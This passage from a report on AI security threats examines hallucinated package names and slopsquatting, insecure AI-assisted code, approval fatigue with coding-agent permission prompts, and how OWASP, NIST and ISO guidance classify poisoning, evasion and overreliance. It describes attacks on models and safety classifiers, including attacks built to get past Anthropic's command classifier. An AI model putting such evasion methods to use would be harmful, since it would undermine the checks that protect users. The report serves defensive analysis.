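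These rates are close to those of the commercial models two years earlier, and DeepSeek, the only open model, no longer stands out. The comparison is rough because Churilov took names from the code and install commands instead of asking the models for a list. The questions had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make the rates look lower. Many smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some very small.

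All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. These made up under 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all appearances of invented names. An attacker could therefore reach users of several companies' models with a few well-chosen packages. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, by contrast, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model.

### Demonstrations and attacks

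The best-known cases are demonstrations by researchers. In one, Lanyado published a harmless package under the name huggingface-cli, which AI models had invented. It got more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to the security company Aikido, and Alibaba copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered the package name react-codeshift, which seems to blend the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Nobody had planted the name, but Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* reports that AI agents had already spread instructions containing it to 237 code repositories and were still trying to install the package every day. An attacker who registered the name first could have run code on those agents' machines.

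There is less evidence of real attacks. Xygeni describes a malicious npm package called unused-imports, a name that models give instead of the real one, eslint-plugin-unused-imports. It still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, after npm had put it under a security hold. Xygeni takes these downloads as a sign that the package still has victims, but a hold replaces the package with a placeholder, so people who install it now should not get the malware. A person could also leave off the start of the real name by mistake, so it is hard to tell whether the attacker meant to exploit errors by AI models.

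Churilov measured how often anyone registers invented package names. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later. One of the 25 carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the names.

Churilov's list of the 104 names that all five models invented had been public by mistake for six months. One of them was registered in that time, about the same rate as for unpublished names. The groups were too small to reveal a modest effect of publication, but there was no rush to register the listed names.

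The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. The attackers may not have been targeting AI users, but programmers who followed the suggestions while the malware was online would have installed it. Slopsquatting is workable, and at least one invented name has carried malware, but none of these cases has an identified victim.

### Code that works but is not secure

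Programmers can also rely too much on an assistant that names only real packages. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks. They let 33 of them use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of solutions that the researchers rated secure:

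| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a database entry (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

On every task, people with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it did. The people who trusted the assistant most tended to write the least secure code.

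One participant's work on the signing task suggests how this happens. The assistant's code failed to run because it did not import a library it needed. The participant identified the missing library from the error messages, added the import, checked that the program worked and submitted it, but the solution was still insecure. Error messages and ordinary tests seldom reveal that working code is unsafe.

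The evidence for the overall effect is weaker than it looks in the table. Only 14 people worked without the assistant, so each of them accounts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for the participants' backgrounds, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

A slightly earlier experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, *Lost at C* (2022), found a smaller effect. People with an assistant made only 10% more security errors, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). That experiment used only C, and Perry and colleagues found no clear harm in that language either. Assistants have also improved. The 2024 paper cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%. Both user studies tested models from 2022, so their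 figures are a poor guide to the size of the problem today.

Programmers' habit of trusting AI assistants may have changed less than the assistants themselves. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 professional engineers at work and found that they trusted an assistant's security-critical code about as much as its routine code. Years of experience did not reliably predict how secure their work was. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners did. Fifteen engineers are too few to rule out a similar advantage among experienced programmers.

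### Why frequent permission requests weaken review

Coding agents can run commands as well as suggest them, and many ask the user to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of requests. An earlier figure, given in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%.

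Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore also commissioned a test in which each of 1,053 paid testers received one request to approve a plainly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

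The rarity of dangerous requests may explain much of the decline. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A programmer who reads each request for 20 seconds spends 33 minutes a day checking and finds a dangerous one about once every ten days. Skipping the checks saves that time and almost never causes visible harm. The bank's money-laundering investigators had a similar problem with false alarms, but they found real cases fairly often.

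The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a programmer at work would. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous request appeared. If it did not, the group that saw the request late may contain a larger share of people who click through requests quickly, which would exaggerate the decline. The company was also testing its own product, and it published the results when it made the classifier the default instead of user approval.

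Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point switched the requests off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all requests off. A safeguard that interrupts people too often can lead them to turn it off and lose its protection. Users were much more critical of plans, which set out what the agent intends to do, and rejected 39% of them. They may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is unsafe, but they do seem to read it.

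### How OWASP reclassified overreliance

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its 2023 list for applications built on language models had a separate entry for overreliance, *LLM09*. In one of the entry's examples, a model suggests a package that doesn't exist, and a programmer who trusts the suggestion installs a malicious package.

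In the 2025 list, OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* took over ninth place. It calls overreliance "a related issue" that makes false output more harmful. It keeps the package example, which now begins with attackers searching for names that models often invent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, misinformation rose to seventh place in the next edition, from August 2026, and its definition covers false output that influences an agent's action as well as a person's decision.

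The change of name shifts attention from the user's behaviour to the model's output. This suits invented packages, because the attack would be impossible if the model never invented names, however trusting its users were. It suits approval fatigue less well, because the request in Anthropic's test showed the dangerous command accurately. The testers who approved it were not misinformed, but either relied on the agent too much or did not read the request.

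OWASP's separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), comes closer to this problem. Its entry on Human-Agent Trust Exploitation covers cases in which "confident, polished explanations" lead people to approve harmful actions. Auth0's *How to fix five critical AI agent security risks* adds that such an attack is hard to detect afterwards, because the records show that a person approved everything. But the entry still concerns people whom an agent has persuaded, and a tired programmer may approve a command that comes with no explanation.

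### Do automatic checks work better than warnings?

The simplest automatic check looks up each suggested package in the registry. Spracklen and colleagues explain that this fails as a defence because an invented name passes the check once an attacker has registered it. The check catches only unregistered names, which would have failed to install anyway. A list of approved, well-established packages would stop most attacks of this kind, but somebody has to keep it up to date, and programmers sometimes need a package that is not on it.

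Developers can also make models invent fewer names. Spracklen and colleagues tried several methods on two open models:

| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Adding relevant real packages to the prompt | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Asking the model to check its own names | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning on answers without invented names | 2.7% | 10.3% |

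Fine-tuning worked best, but it cut DeepSeek's score on a standard programming test from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) instead monitors the model as it writes and aims to prevent invented names entirely. Any such method needs a list of real packages, and if the list comes straight from a public registry, an attacker can add an invented name to it by registering that name. Churilov's figures suggest this would rarely matter at present, because only about 1% of the invented names had been registered by anyone.

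Registries can stop the attack before anyone has to make a decision. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 16 npm names, but outsiders cannot register four of them because an organization owns their prefix. PyPI's naming rules blocked most of the Python names on an earlier version of the list, though 41 remained open. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) points out that registries could use their records of failed lookups to help identify slopsquatting. Registries could then reserve names that many people or agents try to install.

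Scanners examine what a package does, so they can catch a malicious package whatever its name. But they are not reliable on their own, because attackers can alter packages to evade them, as in *One Detector Fits All*. Anthropic's classifier, which checks commands instead of packages, can also be evaded. In tests by the company Apollo Research, it missed 7% of deliberately designed attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

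A lock file records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a digital fingerprint of its contents. It prevents anyone from swapping a package later, but it does not help when a programmer first adds a malicious one. Colleagues who install from the lock file then get the malicious package too. A lock file is more useful if a company lets agents install only the packages already listed in it and has a person approve each addition. That person would review a few new packages instead of hundreds of commands, and could check who publishes each one and how long it has existed.

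No study here directly compares these measures with warning programmers about invented packages. The closest evidence is Anthropic's test, in which a request for approval, a kind of warning, stopped far fewer dangerous commands than a classifier did. That result may not apply to packages, because a command that installs an invented package looks like any other installation to both people and classifiers, while a command that deletes a database looks dangerous.

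## How NIST guidance treats the three threats

NIST, which writes technical guidance for American government and industry, covers data poisoning, evasion and human overreliance in different publications. AI 100-2 catalogues attacks on AI systems, including poisoning and evasion. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and its companion AI 600-1 cover a broader range of AI risks, including overreliance. Two unfinished projects adapt NIST's general cybersecurity guidance to AI. All of this guidance is voluntary for organizations outside government.

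### AI 100-2: a catalogue of attacks

In AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions:

1. The type of system. Predictive AI sorts or forecasts, like a fraud detector, and generative AI produces text, images or other content.
2. The stage at which the attack happens, training or deployment.
3. The attacker's goal.
4. The attacker's capabilities, such as control over training data or the ability to query the model.
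5. The attacker's knowledge of the system.

The attack stage and attacker's goal in NIST's taxonomy correspond to two of the three axes in the Berkeley taxonomy of 2006. The goals are now to compromise availability, integrity or privacy, the field's usual word for confidentiality. Attacks on generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse, in which an attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on what a model may produce.

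Each type of attack has an identifier that other documents can cite. Applied to some of the cases described earlier, the index gives:

| Case | NIST's class | Identifier | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary attack on SpamBayes | Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Availability |
| Backdoor planted with 250 documents | Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Integrity |
| Stickers on a stop sign | Evasion | NISTAML.022 | Integrity |
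| Text added to malware to fool Cylance | Evasion | NISTAML.022 | Integrity |
| EchoLeak | Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | Privacy |
| Doctors following wrong AI advice | None | None | None |

Some attacks fit NIST's categories less neatly. The focused attack on SpamBayes, which blocks one chosen message, is closest to targeted poisoning (.024), which NIST puts under integrity. The Berkeley group, however, counted the blocking of legitimate mail as an availability violation. Data poisoning appears in both the predictive and generative indexes, but evasion appears only in the predictive one, as .022 and, for attackers who can only query the model, .025. The altered photographs that fooled commercial chatbots therefore have no obvious identifier, although Vassilev and colleagues warn that models combining images and text can be attacked through either.

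Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, so many defences are "empirical and limited in nature", and developers adopt them because they seem to work. The contrast is slightly overstated, since most everyday encryption rests on an unproved assumption that certain calculations are too hard to carry out. Randomised smoothing, which they list among the more resilient defences against evasion, does come with a proof, but only for changes to an input up to a certain size.

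NIST's advice on poisoning depends on the attacker's goal. An availability attack usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and recommends controlling access to training data and recording where it came from. For generative AI, it adds that developers can treat the model as untrusted and limit the damage its output can do.

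The real attacks that the NIST guidance cites are mostly simple. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. The poisoning cases all involved systems that kept learning after release. One was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in less than a day in 2016. In another, someone uploaded many near-copies of a ransomware program to a virus-sharing platform, which caused the ransomware to be misclassified.

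Overreliance is missing from NIST's catalogue because Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures "outside the context of adversarial use", such as inaccuracy. They mention that attackers can "weaponize the trust" people place in generative AI, but they treat that trust as something that makes an integrity attack worse. The catalogue therefore does not cover a doctor who follows an incorrect output from a model that nobody has tampered with.

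### Where overreliance appears

The AI RMF, published in January 2023, is much broader and divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. At the bank, governing would include deciding who answers for the fraud detector. Mapping would establish that analysts see its score while they review payments. Measuring would mean testing how often disguised transfers pass the detector and how often analysts approve fraud that it scored too low. Managing would mean acting on the results, for example by hiding the score until the analyst has made a first judgement.

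The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and poisoning and adversarial examples fall under one of them, "secure and resilient". It covers how people interact with AI mainly in an appendix and in its advice on assigning responsibility for oversight. All three threats therefore fit within the framework, but it is so general that organizations have to work out their own tests.

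AI 600-1 applies the framework to generative AI and is more specific. In this document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the agency describes twelve risks. Overreliance comes under "Human-AI Configuration" and poisoning under "Information Security":

| | Human-AI Configuration | Information Security |
|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong | People defer to AI too much, avoid it needlessly or become emotionally attached to it | AI makes attacks on other systems easier, and attackers target the AI itself |
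| Threats named | Automation bias, over-reliance | Data poisoning, prompt injection |
| Attacker required | No | Yes |
| Linked to "secure and resilient" | No | Yes |

According to NIST, people come to rely too much on generative AI, or rate its output above other sources without good reason, because it is complex and increasingly reliable. NIST treats this overreliance as an example of automation bias, whereas psychologists more often treat automation bias as one of its causes. The same entry also covers underreliance by people who are needlessly "averse" to AI.

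AI 600-1 does not clearly address evasion. The closest it comes is a remark, under the separate risk "Information Integrity", that very subtle changes to text or images can manipulate both human and machine perception.

NIST links each risk to the characteristics of trustworthy AI that it affects (last row of the table). A company might well use those links to assign work, giving poisoning and prompt injection to its security team and overreliance to someone else.

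### Three cybersecurity outcomes applied to a bank

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is older than its AI guidance and covers computer systems in general. Version 2.0 has six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), divided into subcategories that each describe a result an organization should achieve. The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which NIST published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, goes through these subcategories for AI. It covers three "Focus Areas": securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

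Poisoning and evasion mostly concern securing AI systems, but they also matter to defenders who use AI. For example, Skylight evaded Cylance's detector, which was a defensive tool.

The bank example shows why an AI-specific note beside each subcategory could be useful. The examples below start from the CSF's general outcomes, and the suggested additions are illustrations, not NIST's wording.

**Poisoning.** Under subcategory PR.DS-01, organizations should protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data. A bank would normally restrict who can edit payment records, encrypt them and keep backups. These measures would hinder an insider who wanted to flip labels, but they would not stop the simulated fraudster whose transfers the bank itself mislabeled, because nobody tampered with the stored records. It would also help to check how the labels were assigned and to keep recent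 payments out of the training set until customers have had time to report fraud.

**Evasion.** DE.CM-09 calls for organizations to monitor hardware, software and data for signs of trouble. Ordinary monitoring covers malware, intruders and unauthorized changes, but a disguised transfer involves none of these at the bank. The bank could also look for patterns in the transactions its detector rejects, such as a buyer who returns minutes later from the same internet address with a new card.

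**Overreliance.** Under PR.AT-02, organizations should train people in specialized roles to do their work with cybersecurity risks in mind. This training usually covers passwords and phishing. For fraud analysts, the bank could add practice on cases where the score was wrong, and measure how many each analyst approves. The subcategory fits only the part of the problem that involves an attacker, such as an analyst approving a disguised transfer. A security training programme has little reason to cover a loan officer who follows a credit model's accidental error.

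### The dispute over "standard cybersecurity practices apply"

For some subcategories, the draft's entry was "standard cybersecurity practices apply". NIST meant that it had found nothing specific to AI, so an organization's existing security programme was enough. One of NIST's examples is that encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting other stored data.

The phrase became one of two topics at a public working session on 28 April 2026. In the background paper for the session, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), the agency summarized objections from the more than 1,400 comments it had received on the draft:

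- "Standard" means different things in different organizations. In regulated industries it may include legal requirements on safety and quality.
- The phrase is so common in guidance documents that it can hide what is distinctive about AI.
- Language models face prompt attacks, theft of weights and risks from training data that go beyond standard controls.
- Organizations still have to apply their established practices to the AI's components, connections and outputs, and the phrase does not tell them to.

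However, participants had consistently told NIST to build on existing practice rather than invent a separate discipline for AI.

NIST's preferred replacement is "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is more accurate because it reports the result of a search and makes no claim about what is standard. But NIST's preferred definition of the phrase adds that "the activities of the cybersecurity program are sufficient for AI systems", within the limits of acceptable risk. That does not follow, since reviewers may find no special considerations only because nobody has yet discovered the relevant attack. A bank that read such an entry beside the subcategory on stored data could conclude that encryption and access control had dealt with poisoning.

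NIST also offered an alternative definition that doesn't treat the lack of a finding as evidence of safety. It would keep the statement that reviewers found nothing specific to AI, and add an instruction for organizations to ensure the applicable safeguards cover AI components, their connections and their outputs. This definition is longer and gives organizations more to do.

The other topic was the draft's priority scale, which rated each subcategory 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). Commenters found it unclear. NIST now prefers to drop the ratings, partly because a hospital and a shop have different priorities and partly because the ratings could soon be out of date. It also considered replacing them with a scale of how much AI changes each subcategory, from "minimal" to "substantial". That scale would have shown security teams where their existing practices were least likely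 to work, which was the concern in many of the objections to the phrase.

### Control overlays and the list of attacks

The CSF describes results. SP 800-53, another NIST publication, which US federal agencies have to use, is a catalogue of specific measures, called controls, for achieving them. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular situation by selecting controls and adding instructions. NIST is writing overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single AI agent, running several agents, and developing AI.

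The most detailed text so far is an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) issued for a workshop in January. NIST builds each overlay in three steps:

1. Match the attacks in AI 100-2 to controls in SP 800-53.
2. Set apart the controls that an organization should already have. NIST assumes the standard set for systems where a breach would do moderate harm.
3. Adapt the controls to the particular use.

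Each control's entry has a line for the relevant attack identifiers. Under "least privilege", for example, NIST advises organizations to give every user, service, model and data pipeline only the access it needs.

One of the two uses in the outline is recruitment. A predictive model reads résumés, estimates how well candidates would do and carries out the first screening. The employer then updates the model according to who did well in interviews and who was hired. All three threats could occur here:

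- A candidate could add hidden keywords to a résumé to get a higher score, which is evasion.
- Many people could submit résumés designed to shift what the model learns at the next update, which is poisoning.
- A recruiter could accept a wrong score without reading the résumé, which is overreliance. If the recruiter's decision then becomes training data, the next model learns from the mistake.

Several of the proposed controls could help against the attacks. Recording the provenance of data would make poisoned examples easier to trace, and checking inputs could catch hidden text. Other controls suit some uses better than others. NIST proposes accepting inputs only from trusted sources, which is practical for the outline's other example, a model that predicts machine failures from a company's own sensors, but hardly practical for an employer that wants applications from the public.

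None of the proposed controls comes from SP 800-53's awareness and training family. The list is incomplete, and the standard set of controls that NIST assumes already includes general security training. But NIST's method makes the gap likely because it starts from the attacks in AI 100-2. That report excludes failures without an attacker, so no step in the method would lead to a control for overreliance.

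### New names and current status

Anyone looking for these projects now has to search under two names. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies still wrote "AI".

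NIST has renamed the Cyber AI Profile the Cyber SI Profile. On 20 October, it renamed the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). NIST has not changed documents it had already issued, so a project page and the draft it links to can use different terms for the same thing.

The new name can mislead in two ways. "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect well beyond human ability, but the overlays cover ordinary models that screen résumés or predict when a machine will break down. In SP 800-53, "SI" already stands for System and Information Integrity, a family of controls that includes SI-10, which covers checking inputs of any kind. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) says that participants in the January workshop had asked for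 more consistent terms.

| Document or project | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| AI 100-2 | Final, March 2025 |
| AI RMF 1.0 | Final, January 2023, with a revision in progress |
| AI 600-1 | Final, July 2024 |
| IR 8596, the Cyber AI or Cyber SI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| SP 800-53 overlays, COSAiS or COSIS | Outline for predictive AI, January 2026 |

Two of the finished documents are due to change. Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue has an error on page x, which NIST acknowledged in June 2025 and plans to correct in a later edition. That page contains the whole index of identifiers for predictive AI, which the predictive AI overlay depends on. NIST is also revising the AI RMF, because the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those instructions don't concern poisoning, evasion or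 overreliance.

The two cybersecurity projects are late or nearly late. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft of the Cyber AI Profile in 2026, but in November the project's page, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST had aimed to publish the first two drafts of the overlays by the end of June 2026, but in late October that project's page still offered only the January outline. NIST hopes to finish the overlay series in 2027 if it has the resources.

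### What the split helps and what it misses

There are good reasons to keep overreliance out of a catalogue of attacks. Every entry in AI 100-2 describes an attacker's goal and capabilities, which a defender can use to design a test. Testing whether radiologists trust wrong suggestions is different. It requires cases with known answers and usually a different kind of expert to run the test. Treating each such mistake as a security incident would lead investigators to search for an attacker when there is none. ISO, the international standards body, divides the threats in a similar way.

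The division also leaves overreliance on predictive systems with little guidance. AI 600-1 has NIST's clearest account of overreliance but covers only generative AI. The radiologists who followed wrong mammogram categories and the analysts who see a fraud score both use predictive systems, so only the AI RMF's general advice applies to them.

Attacks that depend on a person's mistake are even harder to classify. Attacks that exploit software package names invented by a model involve four of the twelve risks in AI 600-1: false output, overreliance, information security and third-party components. AI 100-2 has no clear identifier for them, because the attacker doesn't tamper with the model, its data or its inputs. If a company assigned each risk to a different team, every team could do its part without anyone testing whether a programmer would install the package.

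The bank has the same problem when a fraudster's disguised transfer reaches a human reviewer. Disguising the transfer is evasion, the reviewer's approval is overreliance, and the resulting wrong label poisons the next training set. An overlay could tell the bank to test its detector and protect its training data. But if the overlay also counted the reviewer as a safeguard, nothing in NIST's method would prompt the bank to measure how often the reviewer catches fraud that the detector scored as safe. Anthropic's test of coding agents showed that a human check can be much weaker than its description suggests.

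NIST recognizes in AI 600-1 that the risks interact, noting that automation bias can make other risks worse and that some of its risk categories overlap. A planned AI RMF profile for power plants, water systems and other critical infrastructure may connect the subjects more closely. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) includes both systems hardened against hostile inputs and systems that keep a person in the loop, but it presents human oversight as a feature that makes AI more trustworthy and does not discuss overseers who defer to the system.

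NIST could close part of the gap without merging its documents. The overlay template already has a line for the assumptions behind each control. If a control works only when a person notices an error, NIST could say so on that line and ask the organization to measure how often people notice errors.

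## How ISO standards treat the three threats

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 27090, a guide to attacks on AI systems, including poisoning and evasion. Like NIST's taxonomy, it does not cover overreliance, which other documents address.

The standard came out on 14 October 2026, according to its ISO/IEC catalogue entry (2026). It aims to help organizations understand, detect and mitigate security threats specific to AI, including their consequences, throughout a system's life. It applies to any organization that develops or uses AI, including charities and government bodies. ISO sells the full text, and DIN, the German standards body, charged at least €233.60 for the ISO/IEC final draft.

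ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a free summary and commentary, gives the structure:

| Part | Subject |
|---|---|
| Clause 5 | Applying information security to AI |
| Clause 6 | Types of potential compromise |
| Clause 7 | Mitigations, and how they interact with threats and with each other |
| Annex A | The life-cycle stages and assets that each attack affects |
| Annex B | AI-specific versions of conventional attacks |
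| Annex C | Federated machine learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data |

The standard covers at least a dozen attacks. Besides poisoning and evasion, they include prompt injection, theft of a model, and membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. Each attack gets about a page, which describes it, discusses its consequences, and explains how to detect and mitigate it. For evasion at the bank, an entry with this pattern might contain the following (an illustration, not ISO's wording):

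- **Description:** A fraudster shapes transfers so that the detector scores them as legitimate.
- **Consequences:** The bank loses money, and the transfers enter its next training set with the wrong label.
- **Detection:** Look for a series of similar attempts soon after a rejection.
- **Mitigation:** Limit repeated attempts, train the detector on disguised transfers, and add a separate check for large payments to new accounts.

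A page is enough space to recommend adversarial training, but hardly enough to explain how to design an adaptive attack, which a developer needs to test whether the training worked. The standard does include a long list of references to research and practical advice.

Even a short entry on evasion fills a gap. In 2024, OWASP's *Threats through use* marked both adversarial training and detecting adversarial inputs as "not covered yet in ISO/IEC standards". An ISO/IEC report on the robustness of neural networks existed, but it did not explicitly cover adversarial inputs.

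### A focus on deliberate attacks

ISO27001security criticizes the standard for dealing mainly with deliberate attacks by capable adversaries. Its blog post *AI security standard 27090*, written before the standard was published, notes that clause 5 opens with "Attacks on AI systems can occur". The post argues that the standard has too little on accidents, design flaws, insiders, and harm to anyone other than the system's owner.

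The wording of the scope also changed during drafting, from "security threats and failures" (ISO/IEC, 2025) to "threats and compromises" in the published version. The new wording fits the contents better because a compromise usually implies an attacker, whereas a failure can be accidental.

Leaving out accidents is reasonable in a catalogue of attacks, for the same reasons as in NIST's catalogue. The limited coverage of insiders is harder to defend, because an employee who can edit labels is well placed to poison a model. A companion standard on AI privacy, still a draft in January 2026, does list insider risk, according to ISO27001security.

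### Conventional attacks on AI assets

Annex B covers attacks that security teams already know, in the form they take against AI. *AI Security Overview*, a free guide by OWASP, the foundation that also ranks software risks, has a list of "new AI assets with conventional threats". It gives an idea of what such an annex can include, though Annex B may divide the attacks differently. According to the guide, OWASP contributed 70 pages to the standard. The table below combines OWASP's list with consequences from van der Veer (2024), *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls*, slides by a contributor to the standard.

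| Conventional attack | AI asset | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Altering data without permission | Training data, or documents that software adds to a prompt | The model misbehaves |
| Stealing intellectual property | The model | A rival can use the copy, or an attacker can practise evasion on it |
| Intercepting confidential data | The model's input | An employee's question leaks, along with company secrets retrieved to answer it |
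| Injecting malicious code | The model's output | Another program runs code contained in the answer |

A company can deal with much of this by extending its existing protections to the new assets, for example by restricting edits to training data as strictly as edits to payment records. Those protections would not stop the fraudster whose transfers the bank itself mislabels as legitimate.

### Where overreliance appears

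The oldest relevant document is TR 24028, a technical report that surveys trustworthiness in AI (ISO/IEC, 2020). Its section "AI specific security threats" covers data poisoning, adversarial attacks, model stealing and attacks on hardware. A later section on "challenges related to the use of AI systems" covers human factors. The 2020 edition was still the most recent in September 2026, according to an ISO/IEC listing in the web store of ANSI, the American standards body.

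The definitions in TR 24028 do not require this separation. The report defines a threat as a "potential cause of an unwanted incident", which could be either an attacker's plan or a doctor's habit of accepting AI advice. It also distinguishes trust, a user's confidence that a system will behave as intended, from trustworthiness, the system's ability to meet expectations in a way that people can verify. In these terms, overreliance can result from trusting a system more than its trustworthiness justifies.

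TR 24028 also lists people among its mitigations, as "human-in-the-loop control points". An organization that reads only the section on mitigations could therefore count a fraud analyst as a safeguard and overlook the risk of overreliance.

ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 guide to managing AI risks, is broad enough to include overreliance. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the identical European edition, builds on ISO's general risk guidance. That guidance defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, so a risk can exist without an attacker. The guide also recommends considering the whole system and its effects on people, which at the bank would include the analysts as well as the model. But it does not give the bank a test for how often analysts approve fraud that the model scored as low risk.

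ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes with which an organization runs its AI. ISO/IEC (2023) included clauses on staff competence and awareness, and an annex of controls. Three groups of controls bear on the threats:

- Controls on data cover its quality, preparation and provenance, which matter for poisoning.
- Controls on operation include monitoring, which could reveal evasion or a poisoned model's mistakes. OWASP's *Threats through use* considers this guidance complete but very abstract.
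- Controls on use cover responsible use and keeping to a system's intended purpose. This is the natural place for measures against overreliance, such as giving analysts practice cases in which the score is wrong.

OWASP's *General controls* names overreliance more directly, listing it with underreliance among the risks that arise because AI is unfamiliar to people and organizations. It puts both under governance rather than under any attack.

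ISO/IEC 42105, a standard on human oversight, was still a draft in April 2026. ISO/IEC (2025) opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft on 24 November 2025, and it was open for public comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. Its scope defines oversight as "human control and monitoring of AI systems". Control alone does not prevent overreliance, since the radiologists in the mammography experiment were free to reject every suggestion and still followed many wrong ones.

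Another ISO/IEC project, at an even earlier stage, is to set requirements for how organizations combine people and machines when they operate AI systems.

### Guidance and certifiable requirements

A guidance document recommends what an organization should do, while a requirements standard states what it "shall" do, so an auditor can check each requirement and certify an organization that conforms. Of the five AI standards compared in DataGuard's *ISO 42001*, only 42001 specifies a management system that an auditor can certify. The standard is voluntary, and European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in March 2026.

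| Document | Subject | Type | Committee | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24028 | Trustworthiness | Survey | AI | Published May 2020 |
| 23894 | Risk management | Guidance | AI | Published February 2023 |
| 42001 | Management system | Certifiable requirements | AI | Published December 2023 |
| 27090 | Attacks on AI | Guidance | Security | Published October 2026 |
| 42105 | Human oversight | Guidance | AI | Draft, April 2026 |

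ISO standards divide the threats partly because different committees handle them. The security committee wrote the guide to attacks, and the AI committee is responsible for the documents on people's use of AI.

### Following poisoned training data through three standards

The standards are most useful in combination. 42001 requires an organization to manage its AI risks, 23894 explains how to assess them, and 27090 describes particular attacks and defences. For the bank's fraud detector, the work could proceed as follows:

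1. **Set the rules (42001).** The bank decides which AI systems its management system covers, assigns responsibility for the detector, and sets criteria for which risks it will accept.
2. **Identify the risk (23894 and 27090).** The bank lists where its training data come from and who could influence them. 27090's entry on poisoning describes the attack, and its Annex A shows which assets and stages of the life cycle are exposed. The bank finds that it labels any transfer as legitimate if nobody reports it.
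3. **Analyse and evaluate it (23894).** The bank estimates how likely poisoning is and how much it would cost, then compares the result with its criteria.
4. **Choose a treatment (23894 and 27090).** The bank considers the defences in 27090 and decides to keep recent payments out of the training set until customers have had time to report fraud.
5. **Record and check it (42001).** The bank lists the risk and the chosen control in a document called a statement of applicability, monitors whether the control works, and audits the process.

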